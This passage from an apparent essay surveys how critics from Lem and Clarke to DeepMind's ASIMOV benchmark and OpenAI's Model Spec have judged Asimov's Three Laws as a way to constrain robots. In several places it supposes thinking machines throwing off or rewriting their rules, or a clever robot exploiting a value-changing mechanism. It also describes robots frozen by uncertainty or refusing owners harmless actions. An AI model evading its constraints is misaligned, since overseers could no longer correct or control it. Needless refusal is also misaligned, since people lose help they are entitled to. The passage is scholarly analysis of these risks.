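Later critics mostly did not take up Lem's argument. The best-known writers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act ethically, found their objections to the Three Laws in Asimov's own stories. Some of them reached conclusions close to Lem's through different reasoning. The scholars who do discuss Lem have relied mainly on his robot fables, which do not mention the Laws.

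### Critics who read Lem

Zebrowski argues that AI ethicists keep starting from Asimov although they would learn more from Lem's robots. She supports the first claim by counting how often books discuss the Laws. *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, which she calls the benchmark text on ethical AI systems, devotes at least eighteen full pages to them. The 2012 anthology *Robot Ethics* mentions them thirteen times across nine chapters, though the updated 2017 volume mentions them much less often. Singer had already remarked in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009) that people who talk about robots and ethics always seem to bring up the Laws. Zebrowski admits that she has brought them up herself, in order to dismiss them.

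Her counts measure how often ethicists mention the Laws, not how many believe in them. She gives no matching count for Lem, only her judgment that serious robot ethicists hardly ever cite his fiction as a starting point. She is also too generous to Asimov when she writes that he "in no way believed" these were good laws for binding robots, since he recommended them for real robots.

She concludes from Lem that engineers who copy the human mind will copy its faults too, so teaching ethics to a humanlike robot would be exactly as hard as teaching it to a person. She does not draw from him the lesson that a thinking machine could throw off its rules. She quotes his "Upside-Down Evolution", in which computer scientists waste generations imitating the brain when they should have imitated instinct. She prefers ethical theories based on practised judgment to those based on rules.

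Zebrowski explains in a footnote that she uses only Lem's fiction because most of his non-fiction has not been widely available in English for nearly as long. So her case for replacing Asimov with Lem leaves out the texts in which Lem criticised Asimov. Her reason is fair for the untranslated book but weaker for the essay on robots, which had been in English since 1970.

She was also writing in 2021, before today's general-purpose models. Her examples are GPT-3 and IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz and then disappointed in medicine. She saw no reason to expect a machine that surpasses people in every area, and she doubted that language alone could produce general intelligence. Models trained largely on text have since made much of that scepticism outdated. Her point that models inherit faults from the text they learn from has held up better. She cites researchers who found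 that GPT-3 had a strong bias against Muslims.

Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, draw warnings from five stories in *The Cyberiad*. One is about a machine that insists two and two make seven, and they conclude from it that a system with autonomy and no control will set its own goals, by a logic people may not understand. That is close to Lem's view of thinking machines, but they never apply it to the Laws, and *The Cyberiad* is the only book by Lem in their bibliography. The story is also weak support for the conclusion, because the machine's mistake in addition is not an obvious example of superior logic. The remedy they find in Lem is a safeguard outside the machine, a "red button" and someone to control it.

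### A robot that freezes

Polish scholars can read Lem's criticism in the original, but they do not always use it. Mazur-Lejman sets out the Laws and notes that Lem's fables contain no comparable code, but does not mention that Lem had attacked Asimov's Laws. A footnote in *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa* does quote one of Lem's objections to them, apparently from *Fantastyka i futurologia*. This objection does not depend on self-revision.

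Lem imagines a robot with very strong safeguards on its values. Because real situations are so complicated that hardly any action is free of moral risk, the robot would spend most of its time paralysed by uncertainty. Nobody wants a machine that freezes whenever someone needs it, so "the constructor himself would have to loosen" the safeguards.

In this argument the robot's makers, not the robot itself, weaken the rules, because a robot that took them seriously would be useless. The argument does not depend on a definition of intelligence and would apply even to a fairly unintelligent robot. The manufacturer in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" had already done much the same to stop needless rescues.

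An engineer could prevent this paralysis by giving the robot a rule for breaking ties, which some of Asimov's later robots have. When two courses of action seem equally harmful, they pick one unpredictably and stick to it. But a robot with this rule is no longer under an absolute ban on harm, so its makers have loosened the safeguard, as Lem said they would.

### The same conclusion from Asimov's stories

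Clarke came to the problem of paralysis through Asimov, and neither of the reference lists in his two-part article includes Lem. He describes a robot that can save only one of two people in equal danger, and another that receives contradictory orders of equal force. In both cases the Laws give the robot no reason to prefer one course to the other.

He found other weaknesses besides deadlock. The words of the Laws are ambiguous, and whoever defines them controls the robot. If its makers taught it to recognise humans by skin colour or accent, it could obey the First Law and still attack everybody else. A robot's knowledge is also limited. In one of Asimov's novels, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot to serve it. The person who drinks the milk dies, although neither robot has knowingly hurt anyone. Finally, the robot needs judgment, and the First Law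 doesn't explain how to compare, for instance, a likely small injury to one person with an unlikely but serious injury to another.

Clarke then tried to write down the further laws that Asimov's stories take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. Another, which he called the Procreation Law, forbids it to help design or build a robot that is not subject to them. This law comes closest to Lem's concern, because a machine that rewrites its own program is in effect designing its successor. Clarke also quoted a scene from *Robots and Empire* in which a robot begins to ask whether robots might modify the Laws themselves, and freezes before it can finish the sentence. But he made little of this possibility, and was more troubled that every added law made the set more complicated and created new problems.

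Clarke concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising a set of rules and applying it. Lem had reached almost the same conclusion a little over twenty years earlier, but one of Clarke's reasons was nearly the opposite of Lem's. Lem thought that the rules would not stay fixed in a thinking machine. Clarke feared that designers would embed the values of the late twentieth century in robots, scattered through the whole system, and that a later culture with different values might be unable to remove them. He therefore wanted people to have some way to change a robot's values. If Lem was right about thinking machines, that would be risky, since a clever robot might learn to use it.

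### Working out what a rule requires

Wallach and Allen discuss the Laws as an example of "top-down" morality, in which designers start from a stated principle and the machine works out what it requires in each case. According to *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011), they think no rule-based approach is adequate, and they note that philosophers do not widely agree on any single moral system. They prefer a machine that models how people develop morally.

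Two Polish legal scholars, Księżak and Wojtczak (2020), illustrate why the top-down method is so hard. In *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego*, they consider a program that plays poker for money and a robot that cleans a warehouse. When the program wins, its opponents lose money, and when the robot cleans well, a worker may lose his job. The law allows both harms. To apply the First Law sensibly, a machine would need to know which harms are permissible, and that knowledge is spread across whole legal systems. It would also have to decide how far to trace each action's consequences, which have no natural end.

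Zebrowski's account of *Moral Machines* says a good deal about Asimov but does not mention Lem. Księżak and Wojtczak, who are Polish like Lem, draw on English-language writers such as Clarke, and not on Lem, when they list the weaknesses of the Laws. The later critics therefore seem to have reached their agreement with Lem independently, and they agree with him only in part. The top-down problem is much closer to Lem's frozen robot than to his claim that a thinking machine can rewrite its goals, since even a machine that could never change its program would have to decide whether winning at poker is harmful.

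The New Atlantis objects that a machine taught morality by people would inherit their confusion and disagreement. Zebrowski makes much the same point about machines modelled on human minds, and she credits Lem with it.

### Whether binding a robot would be wrong

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2008), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objected to the Laws on moral grounds. She started from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which two young men bully Andrew, an intelligent and creative robot, and prepare to take him apart for fun. If they order him firmly enough not to resist, he must obey, because the Second Law outranks the Third. Anderson thought that a being like Andrew might well have moral standing, in which case the Laws make him a slave.

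Because it is hard to know whether a machine has moral standing, Anderson also borrowed a point from Immanuel Kant. He denied that people have direct duties to animals but still condemned cruelty to them because it makes people crueller to one another. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to mistreat a robot that resembles us closely enough. Anderson concluded that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the machine's status. She suggested beginning with programs that advise people on ethical questions, which would not require settling that status.

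Księżak and Wojtczak, citing the roboticists Robin Murphy and David Woods, present the difficulty as a dilemma. A robot that could understand everything the Laws require would be very like a human being, and it would then be hard to justify treating it as a slave. *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa* also finds it ethically doubtful that the Laws put human safety above the existence of self-aware machines, but adds that Lem objected to the Laws on different grounds.

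Anderson's argument does not depend on Lem's work. Lem held that people could not permanently bind a thinking machine, whereas Anderson's objection is that doing so would be wrong. If Lem was right, no one could guarantee Andrew's servitude, but it would still be wrong to try. Anderson's objection matters most if Lem was mistaken and engineers could build a robot that understands its position and can never refuse an order.

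In a related complaint, Robohub argues that people need the freedom to harm themselves, though it grants that the Laws are an appropriate ethics for a robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe. A robot that strictly followed the First Law might refuse to let its owner climb a ladder. This fault lies in what the rule demands, and making the rule unbreakable would make it worse.

### Rules for the people who make robots

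In 2010 a group of British researchers drafted principles of robotics that avoid the question of binding a machine to rules. Zebrowski reports that they listed Asimov's Laws first and then set them aside as neither realistic nor useful. Their own principles treat robots as tools and products, and humans as the responsible agents. Designers must make robots safe and not use them to deceive vulnerable people, and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

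The European Parliament attempted something similar in February 2017 but kept Asimov's Laws. Its resolution on civil law and robotics put them first among its general principles, but addressed them to the designers, producers and operators of robots because nobody can turn the Laws into machine code. Księżak and Wojtczak think this works badly. The First Law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so the owner of a private medical robot might have to offer its help free of charge to everyone who needed it. Some robots cannot help at all, such as a robot vacuum cleaner when a person is drowning in the bath.

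Lem's argument does not apply to rules of this kind, because they do not assume that the designer is unable to disobey. If a designer breaks them, a court can hold the designer liable. A milder form of his problem arises if a robot changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, because someone has to decide whether the manufacturer is still to blame. Księżak and Wojtczak suggest that responsibility might pass to whoever services or owns the robot, or that several parties might share it.

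They also expect that a much more capable AI would have to make choices that nobody could program in advance. It would then make sense to address the rules to the robot as well, and to withdraw it from use if it broke them. Such rules would resemble human laws, which work fairly well although anyone can break them, but they would lack the guarantee that made Asimov's Laws attractive.

### What defenders of written rules can say

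In 2016 the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers published the article "We Need Ethical Robots. Asimov's Laws Are a Good Way to Start". The article claims only that the Laws are a start, which is easy to defend. Clarke, for example, rejected the Laws but still drew a long list of design problems from them, which he could hardly have done with a vaguer proposal.

Others defend rules by comparing robots with people. Mazur-Lejman quotes Ronald Arkin, an engineer who works on military robots. Arkin wants to write the laws of war into a robot's software, rather than reproduce human moral reasoning. He argues that robots would break these laws less often than soldiers do because they feel no fear or frustration. Doing better than soldiers is a lower standard than Asimov's, and perhaps a more sensible one. Lem's argument about thinking machines has little force against Arkin's proposal, because his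 robots are not supposed to think for themselves about morality. Clarke's objections still apply, since the robot has to tell a soldier from a civilian.

Google DeepMind has revived the idea of written laws in a form that neither Asimov nor Lem described. Its AutoRT system, announced in January 2024, used a language model to propose tasks for a fleet of robots. The engineers gave the model a "robot constitution", a list of rules partly inspired by Asimov that required it, among other things, to reject tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. They also made the robots stop automatically if the force on their joints grew too great, and a human supervisor kept the robots in sight with an off switch at hand.

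In 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They released the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of test cases for the AI models that control robots. They used AI to generate undesirable situations from images of real scenes and from hospital injury reports. The tests concern dangers that a collision sensor would miss, because recognising them requires understanding the situation.

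The researchers also had models write constitutions from such material and then amend them, adding nuance to rules that were too crude. With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgments agreed with human ones in 84.3 per cent of cases, more often than with no constitution or with constitutions that people had written.

These results answer part of Clarke's case. A language model uses broad common knowledge to interpret a rule, so its designers need not define "harm" in advance, and they can correct a bad rule by editing its text. But the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six. The researchers deliberately chose difficult situations, so this is not an accident rate, but it is far from Asimov's promise that a robot cannot knowingly injure anyone.

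The work doesn't refute Lem, because a constitution of this kind is a text that the model reads and usually follows, not a built-in constraint in his sense. In the amending process, a machine even revises the rules, though people choose whether to adopt the result. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would keep to its constitution if it had a reason to get round it.

### Firm boundaries and judgment

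OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, combines firm boundaries with judgment. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The models are meant to serve what people value, within the company's boundaries and under human oversight. This combination meets several of the objections to the Three Laws. A model that uses judgment in ordinary cases need not freeze whenever its instructions conflict, and its designers need not foresee every case. They can keep firm rules for the few matters where they prefer a model that is sometimes too rigid to one that makes exceptions. Lem predicted that constructors would have to loosen their robots' safeguards, and OpenAI has left most of its models' safeguards loose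 from the start.

A critique of fixed rules therefore applies to only part of such a document. Lem's objection would apply in full to the boundaries if someone relied on an intelligent model being unable to cross them. But a company can treat a written boundary as firm policy without assuming that the model is unable to cross it, and can combine it with training, monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access.

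The objection to fixed rules does not apply to the part that relies on judgment, but that part depends on the model having good judgment and keeping it. The model also needs judgment to recognise when it has reached a boundary. If the boundary forbids helping with a weapon, for example, the model must still decide whether a question about chemistry is a request for such help.
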